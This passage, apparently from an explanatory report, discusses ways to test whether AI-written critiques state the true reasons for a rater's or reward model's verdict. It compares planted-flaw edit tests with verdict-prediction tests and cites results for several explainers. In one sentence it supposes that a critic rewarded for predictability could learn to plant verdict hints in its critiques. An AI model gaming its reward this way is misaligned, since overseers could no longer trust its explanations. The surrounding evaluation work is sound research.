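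For flaws like these, testers could instead add the flaw to sound work, as studies of planted errors do, because muddling a clear argument is easier than fixing a muddled one. Testers could also have several editors repair the same flaw independently and average the results. If the weights differ greatly between editors, the test has not isolated the flaw.

### Predicting the verdict from the critique alone

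Another test takes less effort because it requires no edits. A reader who has not seen the work reads the critique and predicts the rater's verdict. If critiques contain the reasons for verdicts, these predictions should be accurate.

The leaflet summary shows why this is too easy. A reader would correctly predict a low mark from any of A, B or D. Tone can also reveal the verdict. "This summary is very poor" predicts a low mark without naming any flaw, and deleting such sentences would still leave some hints in the wording of the rest. If developers rewarded a critic for making its verdict predictable, it could learn to put more of these hints in its critiques.

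He and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same explanations. In their prediction test, a model received both answers and one explanation, and had to pick the winner using that explanation alone. The model therefore had more information than a critique alone would provide, but the comparison with the editing test is still useful. These are the results for one reward model.

| Source of the explanations | Preference predicted correctly | Passed both edits |
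|---|---|---|
| An older method with a fixed list of qualities | 74.5% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 35.6% |
| Best trained explainer | 91.6% | 48.4% |

The first two sources predicted the reward model's preference equally well, but GPT-4o's explanations passed both edits much more often. The prediction test has the same weakness as the regression by Hosking and colleagues, because a feature that only accompanies the real cause can also predict the preference.

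Predictions are more informative when readers have to apply the critique to other work, such as a summary that is too long but gives the correct dose. Readers of A would then predict differently from readers of B. Testers can use existing summaries for this instead of editing new ones. But unless the summaries differ in only one respect, a critique can still pass by naming a feature that accompanies the flaw behind the judgment.

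A failed prediction is not conclusive either. Someone who reads only that a summary is over the word limit may expect it to lose half a point, when raters take off two. The reader would then predict the mark badly even though B names the flaw that drove it. Comparing versions would avoid this, because the reader would only have to say which one raters scored higher.
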